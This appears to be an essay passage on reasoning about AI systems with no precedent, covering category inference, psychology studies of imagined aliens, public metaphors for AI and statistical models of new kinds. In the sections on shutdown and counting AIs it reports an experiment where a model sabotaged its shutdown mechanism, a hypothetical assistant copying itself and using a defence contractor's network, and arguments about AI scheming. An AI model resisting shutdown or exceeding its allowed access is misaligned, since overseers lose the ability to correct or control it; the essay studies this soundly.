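# Reasoning about AI systems that have no precedent

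## What it means for an AI system to have no precedent

An unprecedented AI system is a possible system whose combination of properties falls in no category of things observed so far. Legislators, safety researchers and philosophers regularly reason about such systems because they want rules and precautions to be ready before the systems are. They usually begin by putting the system in a familiar category. Things in a category share many correlated properties, so knowing some of them lets one guess the rest. Someone who decides that a future AI is a kind of person, tool, animal or company can then infer that it has the other properties of that category. This inference is quick and often right, as when the buyer of an unfamiliar make of car expects it to have brakes. It becomes doubtful when the new thing has some of a category's usual properties but lacks others, which may well be true of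 many future AI systems. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, were themselves hypothetical not long ago, so people can now check some of the older guesses against them.

### One system under four names

Take an AI system that does scientific research. It runs as thousands of copies at once, each working on its own part of a problem, and it merges what the copies learn back into one. It has no aim that outlasts its current task. This is the merging system, and anyone who had to deal with it would soon want to know three things: whether it is one thing or many, whether it resists shutdown, and who answers for what it does. Four familiar names give these answers:

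| If it is a... | One or many? | Does it resist shutdown? | Who answers for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | One | Yes, as people want to go on living | The person |
| Team | Many | The team may disband quietly; no member would agree to die | The members, and whoever directed them |
| Tool | One per item, by custom | No | The user or the maker |
| Company | One, however the staff changes | Its managers may fight a closure | The company, out of its own assets |

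The answers conflict in every column.

Lawyers have already run into the problem of counting AIs. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household in 2030 whose AI assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives, because some AI in the chain used a defence contractor's network. Were the assistant and its copies one agent or eighteen? The article proposes counting by goals, so that AIs pursuing the same goals belong to one agent however many programs are running. In its example of the twins Anna and Betty, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty if Betty cares nothing for Anna, but a court has to treat the twins as one if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants. The method needs goals that last, though, and the merging system's goals end with each task. Counting by goals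 would make it a different agent on Tuesday than on Monday, even though it still had Monday's memories.

There are other ways to count AI systems. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained language models on five different answers to what the word "I" refers to, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the single running instance and the whole model family. For humans, such answers almost always pick out the same thing. As Murray Shanahan observes in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), nobody can copy a human self or assemble one from pieces, while both are easy to do with a language model. Calling an AI system a "tool" helps even less than the table suggests. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), philosophers long doubted that artifacts have identity criteria, meaning rules for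 when an artifact remains the same thing or when two artifacts are one.

Whether the system resists shutdown depends partly on whether its instances count as one system or many. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all instances of a model share their goals, ending one conversation doesn't obstruct those goals, because the other instances carry on. It could obstruct an instance with goals of its own. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the prompt told it to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that this was their only copy. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the evidence is weak because a change of wording can alter a model's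 output for many other reasons. For the merging system, judging from the description alone, the answer depends on when the shutdown happens. Stopping a copy before a merge destroys its findings, stopping it just afterwards destroys nothing, and between tasks the system has no aim that a shutdown could frustrate.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin, a prominent defender of the tool view, thinks the key question about responsibility is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when an AI causes harm. Arbel and colleagues think this is not enough for AIs whose decisions no human reviews. They argue that when a shop employee goes on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could act only against the shop. They propose a new legal form, the "A-corp", which identifiable humans own and AIs run. It holds property in its own name, and people it harms can sue it. The argument relies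 on deterrence, because a competent agent avoids conduct that would lose it resources it needs for its goals. But a fine that arrives three months after the merging system's task has ended doesn't frustrate any goal the system still has. Its human owner would still feel the loss, so Balkin's question of how to divide rights and duties among humans remains.

### Categories as clusters of properties

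We can infer so much from one word because certain properties tend to occur together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI safety, developed this idea in a series of blog posts in 2008. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* treats every object as a point in an imaginary space with one dimension for each property, including mass, volume, colour and even each letter of an animal's DNA. Heavier robins tend to be bulkier, so their points fall roughly along a line. Many such correlations make the points form clusters. Robins, sparrows and pigeons are near the middle of the bird cluster, penguins and ostriches are further out, and a human such as Abraham Lincoln is far outside it.

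Such a cluster may have no property that every member has and every outsider lacks. Penguins are birds that do not fly, but "feathered flying things" is still a serviceable definition of birds if it helps the listener identify the right cluster. Yudkowsky's other example is closer to the problem with the merging system. Usually one woman conceives a child, gives birth to it and raises it. When different women do these things, people speak of genetic, surrogate and adoptive mothers, and a listener can no longer infer from the word "mother" alone which of the usual facts hold.

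In *Disguised Queries*, a factory worker sorts objects into a bin for "bleggs" and a bin for "rubes". The table combines the details of that post with the list of typical properties in *Neural Categories*.

| Object | What the worker can see and feel | Vanadium inside? | Glows in the dark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blegg | blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible, opaque | about 98% | almost always |
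| Purple blegg | purple, otherwise as above | 95% | no figure, but probably |
| Hard blegg | hard, otherwise as above | 92% | no figure, but probably |
| Ordinary rube | red, cube-shaped, smooth, hard, translucent | typically palladium instead | almost never |
| Mixed-up object | orange, spherical, furred, translucent, with green tentacles | no earlier cases | no earlier cases |

Someone who is told only that an object is a "blegg" can guess what is inside it and whether it glows in the dark without checking. The guess is good because it is based on earlier bleggs, and it becomes slightly less reliable when the object lacks one of their usual properties.

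People seldom notice that they are guessing. *Words as Hidden Inferences* describes someone who has drawn eleven blue eggs and eight red cubes from a barrel. The next object feels like an egg, so the person expects it to be blue, based on nineteen draws. Once blue eggs have a name, the person simply thinks "it's a blegg" and no longer notices that the expectation is based on those draws.

Now suppose that an ordinary-looking blegg turns out to contain palladium. It belongs in the rube bin, because the factory sorts for metal. But a worker who wants to know whether it glows should treat it as a blegg, because bleggs with palladium inside glow about as often as other bleggs. "Is it a blegg?" therefore stands in for different questions on different occasions. Yudkowsky calls this a disguised query. "Is the merging system a person?" is also a disguised query, with at least three questions behind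 it. For human beings, a single answer serves for all of them, because one body, one memory, lasting aims and legal responsibility go together in nearly every adult anyone has met. These features do not go together in the merging system. The factory also has a scanner that assigns doubtful objects to one of the two bins. It would assign the tentacled sphere to a bin too, even though no earlier object is much of a guide to the sphere. Similarly, people who have only "person" and "tool" to choose from will get an answer whether or not past cases support one.

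### Three degrees of novelty

How much trouble a lack of precedent causes depends on how much the system differs from earlier ones. The mildest case is a new member of a known category, which has the usual properties with small variations. The next release in an existing series of language models is normally an example. Its developer has trained it in much the same way as the last one, and most of what users know about the old model still applies.

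A new combination joins familiar properties that nobody has seen together. Agent swarms were a new combination when they appeared. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, a model that its developer says can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Swarms delegate work as offices do and argue in sentences as people do, but they can also be copied like any computer program, and no office could copy its staff. Unseen combinations are bound to be common. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* calculates that forty yes-or-no properties allow 2⁴⁰ different objects, which is more than a trillion. Real things have far more than forty properties.

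The merging system is also a new combination, although similar ideas have been proposed. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), a computer scientist's survey, describes Ben Goertzel's "mindplex", a set of cooperating units that are each a mind. It also reproduces a 2007 list by Kevin Kelly that includes a mind able to clone itself and remain "in unity with clones". These entries name possible minds but provide no observations of them.

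A new kind of system has properties, or links between properties, that no known category shows. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives language models as an example. Evolution shaped animals to survive, reproduce and cope with one another, whereas training shapes a language model to imitate human text and then to collect rewards on set tasks, and companies then select the versions that users like. One result, in his account, is that a language model's abilities are much more uneven than an animal's. His example was counting the letter r in "strawberry", which models got wrong even though they could do far harder things. If a person can write a proof, we can safely assume that they can count letters, but this link between abilities may not hold for a new kind of system.

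How novel a system is depends on which properties one counts. Karpathy grants that language models remain rooted in human intelligence because they learned from human writing. The process that formed them makes them a new kind, though their vocabulary and subject matter are close to those of human authors. The merging system is ordinary software to a technician who looks at its chips and code. No neutral list of properties settles the matter. Distances on Yudkowsky's map of birds follow similarity as people perceive it, and he lets the space include mass, volume and density, though any two of these determine the third. One can therefore lengthen a list of shared properties almost at will. It is better to choose the properties according to the question at hand. For shutdown, the relevant properties are the system's aims and how stopping it would affect them, not the make of its chips.

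### The space of possible minds

*The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, warns against generalising about all possible minds when the familiar categories are too narrow. It describes a map on which all human beings fit into a tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Around the dot are minds that may be far smarter but are still recognisably people, then everything those might grow into, and then all other minds, including AI designs that resemble none of these. On this view, "AI" is about as informative as a word for everything that isn't a duck. Yudkowsky adds that, even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that all of them do some particular thing has roughly two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true.

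One of the post's arguments is weaker than the rest. ATP synthase, a molecular machine in living cells, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Yudkowsky contrasts this with AI designs, any two of which might differ more than a human and a petunia. Phil Goetz objected in the comments that a shared building block does little to limit what can be built from it. Every English document uses the word "the", for example, but *Hamlet* is nothing like a restaurant menu. Goetz still agreed that the space of possible designs is very large.

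Yampolskiy argues for the same conclusion more formally. If minds are programs, each can be written as a string of binary digits, and every such string is a whole number. A mind whose favourite number is N can be copied and the copy's favourite number changed to N + 1. Repeating this without end gives infinitely many minds, whereas only about 100 billion human minds have ever existed. But the minds in this series differ in a single stored number and could be alike in everything else, so the proof establishes less variety than it seems to. The case for variety has to rest on differences in design, which Yampolskiy also describes. Systems could control one body, several or a changing number, and could have fixed goals, randomly changing goals or no final goals at all.

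Minds very unlike human ones are possible, but which of them anyone will build is a separate question, and writers have often confused the two. *Artificial Fun* (2016) argues from the vastness of the space of possible minds, and the limited number of algorithms a human mind can perform, that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. But "most" has no fixed meaning in an infinite list, because the share of any kind of item can depend on the order of the list. If the whole numbers are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are even. If two odd numbers are listed before each even one, every number still appears, but only a third are even.

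The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. Someone draws an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- Pick two random points on the circle and join them: 1/3.
- Pick a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius: 1/2.
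- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint: 1/4.

Each method of drawing the chord sounds fair, and the question has no answer until someone specifies which method to use. Belrose and Pope (2024) had already attacked this type of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they targeted the argument that future AIs may well scheme against people because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

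A commenter on the forum post replied that goals friendly to humans make up a tiny share of the space under almost any measure, unless friendliness is built into the measure. The poster answered with a biological analogy. He supposed that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet legs are common among such creatures because evolution selects for them. The analogy seems enough to show that a small share of the space does not by itself imply a small probability. It does not show that friendly goals are likely, and the poster conceded that a count is some evidence, though weaker the further it is from how developers actually train these systems. Yampolskiy lists the distribution of minds across the space as a topic still to be studied. Yudkowsky advises asking what a particular mind's makeup causes it to do.

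We can't get the answers about the merging system from the familiar names or from the space of all minds. We need to work out which inferences still hold when a case fits no category, and how to tell. It seems safe to infer that the system will need computing hardware, because that relies only on its being a program. The inference that it would dread the deletion of a copy relies on its being like a person in the very respect in which it differs from one. Most inferences fall between these two, and confidence is a poor way to sort them. People tend to fill in what they imagine from things they know, and words like "same" and "person" may have no settled use in a case this strange.

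## How people fill in the properties of things they have never seen

Someone who hears about the merging system for the first time will picture it, even though the description leaves out most of the details, such as whether the copies quarrel, whether one of them is in charge, and whether the system minds interruptions. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people fill in missing details like these, often by asking them to draw animals from other planets.

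### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw an animal from a planet very different from Earth. Most of the animals had limbs, sense organs, and matching left and right halves, much like animals on Earth. When Ward added that the animal had feathers, people relied more on birds, and those who reported thinking of birds were more likely to draw birdlike features. When he said it had scales, people relied more on fish. *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work* later used a shortened version of the task with Russian and Emirati participants, and scored the drawings for symmetry, two eyes and four limbs because most people's creatures have these features.

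Ward calls this tendency structured imagination and explains it by the "path of least resistance". People asked for something new start from a known example that comes to mind easily, usually something as specific as a dog, because this saves some of the effort of inventing. They project the dog's properties onto the new animal and then change whatever the task requires. This resembles carrying over a property from a category, but it is riskier because a category summarises many cases, whereas a single example may be unusual and was chosen only because it came to mind easily. *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* (Jern and Kemp) gives a mathematical account of how people generate new examples and categories.

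Ward and four colleagues tested this explanation in experiments published in 2002. They first had 30 students list the first twenty animals they thought of. The lists contained 147 different animals, and 28 of the students included "cat". Another 71 students drew and labelled an animal from a distant planet, handed in the drawing, and then wrote down what had influenced it. Forty-five of the 71 (63%) named specific Earth animals. They named 32 different animals, and only the goldfish, the pterodactyl and the slug were missing from the first group's lists. Animals that more students had listed also tended to influence more of the drawings. The correlation was 0.49, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it rose to 0.67 when the researchers left out humans.

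Only one of the 30 students had listed humans as animals, yet 12 of the 71 based their creature on a human, more than on any other species. Ward and his colleagues suggest two explanations. People may think of "animal" as the opposite of "human" when they list animals, but contrast alien life with all life on Earth, so that humans become one of the examples they draw on. Or people may understand animals in general by comparison with themselves. In a related study by Ward's group, arms and opposable thumbs brought humans to mind equally readily, but only thumbs led students to draw more humanoid aliens, apparently because thumbs are more central to the idea of a human being. This study bears more directly on AI because students also rated intelligence, the attribute AI is named for, as central to that idea, along with emotional complexity.

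The path of least resistance does not explain everything in the drawings. Nearly all the creatures in the 2002 study had at least one standard sense organ (99%) and at least one standard limb (97%), and 91% were symmetrical. The shares were about the same whether or not the student had named an Earth animal. Some students may have used an example without noticing, and others may have relied on a general idea of what an animal is, which is closer to ordinary inference from a category. Students who named an animal produced less original creatures, averaging 3.2 on a seven-point scale against 4.3 for the other students.

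The easiest example to recall is not always the most typical. In a further experiment, 176 students rated animals and tools for typicality, familiarity and other qualities. After the researchers controlled for the other ratings, how easily an example came to mind still predicted its use, but typicality did not. People imagining future AI may therefore rely on a fictional machine because a popular film made it easy to recall, even if it is a poor guide to real ones.

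### Asking for something stranger

Ward's group tested whether people drop familiar examples that plainly don't suit the task, using imaginary tools and fruit as well as animals. The table shows the share of participants who named specific Earth examples as influences.

| What people had to imagine | Instruction | Named Earth examples |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | no special instruction | 63% |
| Tool for an intelligent species | no special instruction | 64% |
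| Tool for an intelligent species | the species has no arms, legs or other appendages | 72% |
| Fruit | no special instruction | 66% |
| Fruit | be as creative as you can | 62% |
| Fruit | use your wildest imagination and don't feel bound by Earth fruit | 48% |

People who designed tools for a creature without hands relied on Earth tools at least as often as the other group, but they adapted them to the creature. Only 23% drew a handle, compared with 73% of the other group, and many added a mouthpiece or a harness instead. Ward and his colleagues suspect that adapting the tools used up the attention people would have needed to look for a better starting point. When people invented fruit, asking them to be creative made the fruit more original but did not significantly reduce their use of Earth fruit. Telling them explicitly that they did not have to rely on Earth fruit did reduce it, though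 nearly half still named some.

People who imagine the merging system may do something similar. If they are told that it has no aim that outlasts its task, they will probably remove long-term ambition from the human researcher they started with. They may still leave in a wish to keep living, because nothing in the description drew their attention to it. This is a guess based on the tool experiment, since nobody appears to have run an equivalent one with AI systems.

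Changing what the thing is called seems to reduce people's reliance on familiar properties more than asking them to make it strange. *Task Demands and Generative Thinking* (Ward and Sifonis, 1997) compared three versions of the alien task with 105 college students. One group was asked to imagine animals. A second was asked to make them as different from Earth animals as possible, and produced more unusual numbers of eyes and limbs but was just as likely as the first group to include the standard senses and limbs. The third was asked to imagine "things that might live" on another planet, with no mention of animals. This group was significantly more likely to leave out standard senses and limbs, although 75% of its members still included them.

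*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* argues that the instructions in all these experiments bring familiar examples to mind, so the experimenters may be causing some of the conformity. Its own participants saw a group of abstract shapes and had to invent another member. The criticism is fair, and it limits what the alien drawings reveal about imagination in general. It matters less for AI, because people nearly always encounter a new system with a label such as "assistant" or "agent", which also brings familiar examples to mind.

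### Combining familiar things

The merging system resembles a researcher in one respect, a computer program in another and a crowd in a third. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, argue that such mixtures are a problem for Ward's account because they have no single familiar source. They gave art and design students pairs of words for familiar objects and asked them to draw a hybrid of each pair. In the 356 drawings, the students preferred a definite overall shape to none, and usually took it from one of the two objects. They also favoured shapes ranked higher on a scale that runs from humans down through dogs, cars, knives and trees to things like sponges. A cross between a man and a tree would tend to have a man's outline.

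Shen and Gil disagree with Ward less than it seems. His students could name several animals as influences, and Shen and Gil agree with him that familiar things constrain what people invent. They add a rule about which of two sources dominates, and it ranks humans first. If the rule held for behaviour as well as shape, the human researcher would dominate most people's idea of the merging system, and the program would supply the details. But the ranking describes the shapes people draw, so it doesn't directly cover a system's aims.

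### What people compare AI with

Ward measured which animals came to mind by having students list them. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) did something comparable for AI by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...", with about a thousand new participants in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and yielded 11,790 usable answers. Tools and brains accounted for about 10% each, search engines for 9%, and assistants and robots for 8% each. Smaller groups compared AI to a child, a genie, a dog or a god, and 57 people compared it to a thief.

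The researchers measured anthropomorphism by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI" better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher". On this measure, human-likeness rose by 34% over the period. A separate score for warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people mentioned friends and teachers towards the end, and fewer mentioned computers and search engines. These trends rest on only twelve monthly values, ending in August 2024. The pronoun test can also miss anthropomorphism, since many of the people who chose "brain" credited AI with human-level thinking, but "it" suits a brain perfectly well.

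Cheng and colleagues have indirect evidence that people also carry over the properties of whatever they compare AI to. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the metaphors and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21%. For willingness to adopt AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. But trust could also influence the choice of metaphor, since a person who already trusts a chatbot has a reason to call it a friend. Participants also didn't have to predict what an unfamiliar system would do, so the study resembles Ward's listing task more than his drawing task.

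Researchers use familiar names too. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a scheme that classifies workplace AI by its autonomy and by how involved the human is. An AI with little autonomy is a "tool" if the human is barely involved and a "servant" if the human is closely involved. An AI with a lot of autonomy is an "assistant" or a "mediator". The merging system, left alone with a research problem, would count as an assistant. The scheme is based only on autonomy and human involvement, but the word "assistant" also suggests one helper with one employer.

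When people rate the mental capacities of AI systems directly, they give much lower ratings than the metaphors suggest. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including a rock, a plate and a hard drive. Psychologists often divide such ratings into agency, which covers planning and acting, and experience, which covers feeling. The participants rated AI systems between inanimate objects and ants on agency, and they rated ChatGPT about as capable as a rock of feeling pleasure and pain.

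Someone can compare AI to a friend and still think it feels no more than a rock does, because the comparison may concern only its helpfulness. What people report is also known to differ from how they behave. Cheng and colleagues point out that people may treat computers as social partners without realising it. Answers about consciousness are even harder to interpret. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) observes that nobody has systematically studied the states of mind behind them, so "yes, it's conscious" may express a settled conviction or be only a manner of speaking. It also reports that experts widely agree that current chatbots are not conscious, or else regard the evidence as inconclusive.

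Many critics blame anthropomorphism on the way journalists and companies write about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 US participants. Most read articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or neutral language. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

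The researchers compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both technologies combined, twelve of the thirteen measures favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the last was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change), and they lost confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). So one reading session can change opinions, but the choice of verbs had very little effect.

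Wording may still matter for unprecedented systems. Both versions described the same kinds of technology, which many of the readers had probably used, so they could rely on their own experience. Nobody has experience of the merging system. Hou and colleagues also changed how sentences were phrased but not what the system was called. The name may matter, since the students who heard "things that might live" instead of "animals" imagined different creatures. The researchers also leave open that repeated exposure over months could have effects that a single session misses.

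### Between living things and artefacts

People may place AI in a new category instead of forcing it into an old one. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) suggests that robots with personalities may form a new basic category of being. Later researchers have noted that laypeople do not treat social robots as typical living things but also seem reluctant to class them as inanimate objects. The ratings of AI agency, which fall somewhere between those of a plate and an ant, seem to support this idea.

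An average in the middle is weak evidence of a third category, however, because it would also result if half the participants thought of a person and the other half of a toaster. To show that people have a third category, a study has to ask the same participants about many properties of the same thing and find a stable pattern that fits neither of the old categories. Saylor, Somanader and colleagues used a suitable design in *How do young children deal with hybrids of living and non-living things* (2011), asking three- and four-year-olds whether humanoid robots, a girl and a camera had various properties of living things and of machines. Other researchers studied how such judgments change with age by asking 415 participants in developmental studies and 156 adults about a human boy, a humanoid robot and control objects. Children generally attributed a mental life and moral standing to the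 robot, though older children increasingly denied that it could feel anything. Adults overwhelmingly denied that it had either a mental life or moral standing.

By adulthood, people seem to see the typical robot as a machine that can act rather than as a half-living thing. This pattern may also vary by culture. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Spatola and colleagues on animism, the belief that objects and places can have life or spirit. Among East Asian participants, animistic beliefs were associated with attributing thought to robots but not emotion. Among Western participants, they were associated with attributing emotion but not thought. Even a stable third category would help people reason about the merging system only if its members were alike in the respects that matter, and people can infer little about a thousand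 merging researchers from a robot vacuum cleaner.

### The robot from the films

The opposite of anthropomorphism is to assume that an AI lacks whatever fictional robots lack. Some of the answers that Cheng and colleagues collected seem to make this assumption. One person compared AI to a robot that tries to think but "has no feelings", and others mentioned the Terminator. Today's systems may well have no feelings, and most experts would accept that claim or suspend judgment, but a film is not evidence for it. Film robots also tend to be literal-minded and awkward in conversation, so someone who relied on them would expect a chatbot to be hopeless at writing a letter of condolence, which a language model can do whether or not it feels anything.

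*The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* cites several studies in which participants were at first reluctant to attribute human qualities to machines but became more willing after thinking about it. Infants distinguish living from nonliving things, and preschoolers can learn to take a remote control as a sign that a moving robot isn't acting on its own. People who wrongly assume that an AI is like a human, or that it is like a film robot, could in both cases be relying on the example that comes to mind most easily. If so, reminding them that AI is "just a machine" may only replace one example with another.

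Experts can also reject too much. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examine eleven official and policy accounts of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools, and find that anthropomorphism is a recurring fault. They object that a G7 warning about "self-replicating" models treats the numbers in a neural network like a virus. They argue that a model "cannot mechanically self-replicate" and can only write code that might copy files if a poorly secured computer runs it. But copying a model's files makes a second working model. The merging system would need no other biological property to become thousands of systems. Osmond and Jego are right that "replicate" is a biological word and that the computer's safeguards deserve attention, but the event the G7 warned about can still happen.

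### From drawings to forecasts

Most of Ward's participants were psychology students who faced no consequences for what they drew, so the findings may not apply to experts who forecast AI. But expertise alone doesn't seem to prevent the habit. Ward found that science fiction writers also relied on Earth animals. In a study by Jansson and Smith, engineers designing spill-proof cups and measuring devices for blind people copied features of a sample design even though they had been told to avoid them. Freire and colleagues remark that AI experts also use language that implies intentions. That is weaker evidence, since a programmer who writes that a model "wants" a file may only be using shorthand.

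The drawing studies measured originality, but a forecaster needs accuracy. An alien with eyes is unoriginal, though an animal that moves around looking for food may well need to sense its surroundings on any planet. Familiar properties sometimes reappear because the same causes are at work, so resemblance to a known example does not show that a prediction is wrong. A forecaster may also have months to work and colleagues who object, whereas the Russian and Emirati participants had twelve minutes to draw their creature. Telling participants not to feel bound by Earth fruit already reduced their reliance on it, so longer criticism could reduce reliance on familiar examples further. But the effort could also go entirely into refining the first idea, as happened with the students who fitted mouthpieces to their hammers.

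The experiments give a reason to check forecasts for properties that nobody argued for. If an expert predicts that copies of the merging system will compete with one another, it is reasonable to ask whether the expert inferred this from how the system works or carried it over from a familiar example, such as an office or an ant colony. If it was carried over, the prediction has no support, though it might still come true.

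A direct test would need AI researchers as participants. One group could list the systems that come to mind, as Ward's students listed animals, while a second group predicted the behaviour of a system they knew only from a written description. The experimenters could call the system a colony for half of the second group and a program for the other half, then see whether the predictions differed on points the description left open. None of the studies described here did this. The experiment would show only where predictions come from, not how often they are wrong. Measuring that would require building the system or checking old forecasts whose authors recorded which examples they had in mind.

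## When statistics about known kinds say something about a new kind

People who picture an unfamiliar system tend to start from one easily recalled example, as Ward's students did when they drew aliens. But they usually know of many kinds, which together are evidence about kinds nobody has seen. A biologist who keeps catching new species of beetle has reason to expect more. If the average length of each species so far is between 40 and 60 millimetres, the next species is unlikely to average a metre. Statisticians and psychologists have studied both inferences, the first about whether a new kind will turn up and the second about what it will be like.

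### How likely is a new kind?

The obvious forecast, which uses past shares, gives a new species no chance of appearing, even though every known species was new once. If 12 of the last 20 beetles belonged to one species, this method gives the next beetle a 12 in 20 chance of belonging to it. The other known species make up the remaining 8 in 20, so the chances of the known species already add up to 1.

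The usual remedy is the Chinese restaurant process, a rule that pictures each new thing as a customer who either joins an occupied table or sits down at an empty one. It keeps back some probability for a new kind:

P(new) = θ / (θ + N)

N is the number of things observed so far. θ (theta) is a positive number that expresses how strongly one expects new kinds, and it works like a number of imaginary earlier observations. When θ is 2, a new kind has the same weight as a known kind with two members. A known kind with n members has a probability of n / (θ + N), so the probabilities of all the known kinds and of a new kind add up to 1.

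This rule ignores how many kinds have turned up. Someone who has caught 20 beetles of a single species and someone who has caught 20 beetles of 20 species get the same answer. The generalised Chinese restaurant process corrects this with two more quantities:

P(new) = (θ + Kα) / (θ + N)

K is the number of kinds seen so far, and α is a number between 0 and 1. When something of a new kind appears, a fraction α of that observation counts towards further new kinds, and the rest counts towards the kind that just appeared. A known kind with n members therefore has probability (n − α) / (θ + N). Setting α to 0 gives the original rule.

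Suppose a biologist has caught 20 beetles of 5 species, and θ is 1. The chance that the next beetle is a new species is 1/21 if α is 0 and 3.5/21 if α is 0.5. The table also shows what happens after one more catch.

| Beetles caught so far | Chance that the next is a new species, α = 0 | The same, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 beetles of 5 species | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 21 beetles, the last of a known species | 4.5% | 15.9% |
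| 21 beetles, the last of a sixth species | 4.5% | 18.2% |

Under the original rule, the chance of finding a new species falls even when the last beetle belonged to one. With α at 0.5, finding a sixth species raises the chance of finding a seventh.

*None of the above* (Navarro and Kemp, 2017) takes the generalised rule from the statistician Sandy Zabell. Zabell derived it by assuming that any sequence of kinds is possible, that the probability of a known kind depends only on how many of its members have been seen and how many things have been seen in total, and that the probability of a new kind depends only on the number of kinds seen and that same total. The derivation also assumes that the order of the observations doesn't matter. The formula with just θ and α holds only if at least two kinds exist.

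### How people judge the chance of a new kind

Navarro and Kemp compared people's judgments with six models. Three used fixed parameter values: the original rule, the generalised rule, and a version with θ set to 0, which makes the chance of a new kind αK/N. The other three were hierarchical versions of these, which estimate θ, α or both from the observations. Each experiment had 200 or 400 online participants.

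| Experiment | What participants did | What changed their answers | Models that reproduced the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judged the chance that the next insect in a trap would be a new species, after seeing up to 6 insects | One more insect of a known species lowered the chance by 9.2 points on average; one of a new species raised it by 7.5 | All but the original rule, some of them poorly |
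| 2 | Made the same judgment after 12 insects | Each additional species among the 12 raised the chance by 7.3 points; an even spread across species lowered it slightly | The two hierarchical models that estimate α |
| 3 | Learned made-up words for objects, then classified a new object | The object's distance from the known ones, and the number of examples in known categories | The three hierarchical models |
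| 4 | Did the same, but saw a picture of only one known object | The same two things, and the number of known categories | The three hierarchical models |

The effect of an even spread in the second experiment is the least obvious. One trap might hold two insects from each of six species, and another seven from one species and one from each of five others. Both contain 12 insects of 6 species, so a rule that uses only those totals gives the same chance of finding a new species in each. But species seen only once suggest that other rare species haven't turned up yet. A model with an uninformative prior on α gives a 36% chance for the lopsided trap and 23% for the even one. Participants' judgments moved in the same direction, though by less than one point for each insect that the researchers moved from a common species to a rarer one. Each of eleven simple rules, such as going by the number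 of species seen once, failed to reproduce some part of the results.

In the third experiment, participants called the new object "new" 71% of the time when it was far from the known objects and 47% when it was nearer. They were also less willing to say "new" when there were more examples of a distant category that hardly anybody assigned the object to. The extra examples couldn't have made the object look more like anything, so people had apparently learned that this language tended to reuse words and applied this to a part of the language where they had seen only one object. The model that estimates both θ and α fitted best or close to best in all four experiments.

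A good fit to people's judgments doesn't show that the judgments are correct, and Navarro and Kemp make no strong claim that any of their models is the right standard. They also expect the results to depend on the subject. Someone interviewing the people of Sydney might keep finding new occupations for as long as the interviews continued, but would soon run out of new categories if they sorted the same people by number of limbs. When there are only a few kinds to find, each discovery leaves fewer and makes the next one less likely.

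### Expectations about categories in general

Someone who knows that a thing belongs to a new kind still has to predict its properties. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used bags of marbles to explain how this is possible. Suppose several bags contain only black marbles and several others only white ones. If the first marble from an unopened bag is black, it's reasonable to conclude that the rest are black too. One marble would normally be weak evidence, but the earlier bags support a general belief that each bag contains a single colour. Goodman used the term "overhypothesis" for this kind of belief about what categories are like, which is learned from several categories and applied to a new one.

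*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a three-level model that can learn such beliefs. The lowest level contains the mix of colours in each bag. The middle level describes the whole stack, through the average share of each colour and how strongly individual bags tend towards one colour. The top level contains the initial expectations about the middle level, which the researchers fixed in advance. The model then uses draws from many bags to estimate the two lower levels together.

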